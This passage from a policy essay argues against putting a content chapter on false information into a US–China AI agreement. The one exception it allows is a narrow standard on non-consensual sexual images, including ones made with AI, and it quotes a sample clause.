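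Better drafting would help a little. Negotiators could require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false and that it did real harm, and they could exempt statements about the government's own conduct. With those changes, the standard might still cover the man who made the Xipeng video and spare the people who guessed at the death toll in Gyirong. But the same police would apply the revised standard, which would have foreign endorsement.

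Defenders of a joint standard could answer that China will punish rumours anyway, so a text that mentions free expression is better than none. Article 6 of the cybercrime convention follows this reasoning, which is reasonable when a treaty will exist regardless. But a US–China agreement on AI does not need a chapter on content, and a free-expression safeguard would have no harm to reduce unless negotiators added one.

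The exception is sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, which nearly every state already restricts. UN members kept offences for child sexual abuse material and for the sharing of intimate images without consent in the cybercrime convention, while they dropped China's clause on false information. A narrow standard might read:

> This standard applies only to sexual images, filmed or made with AI, of a real child or of an identifiable adult who did not consent. It does not cover other obscene material, insults or false statements.

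Beijing would have to accept that the text did not cover its general ban on pornography. Even this version may not be worth the trouble in an agreement on AI safety, because both countries already punish the conduct and their police can work on individual cases without it.
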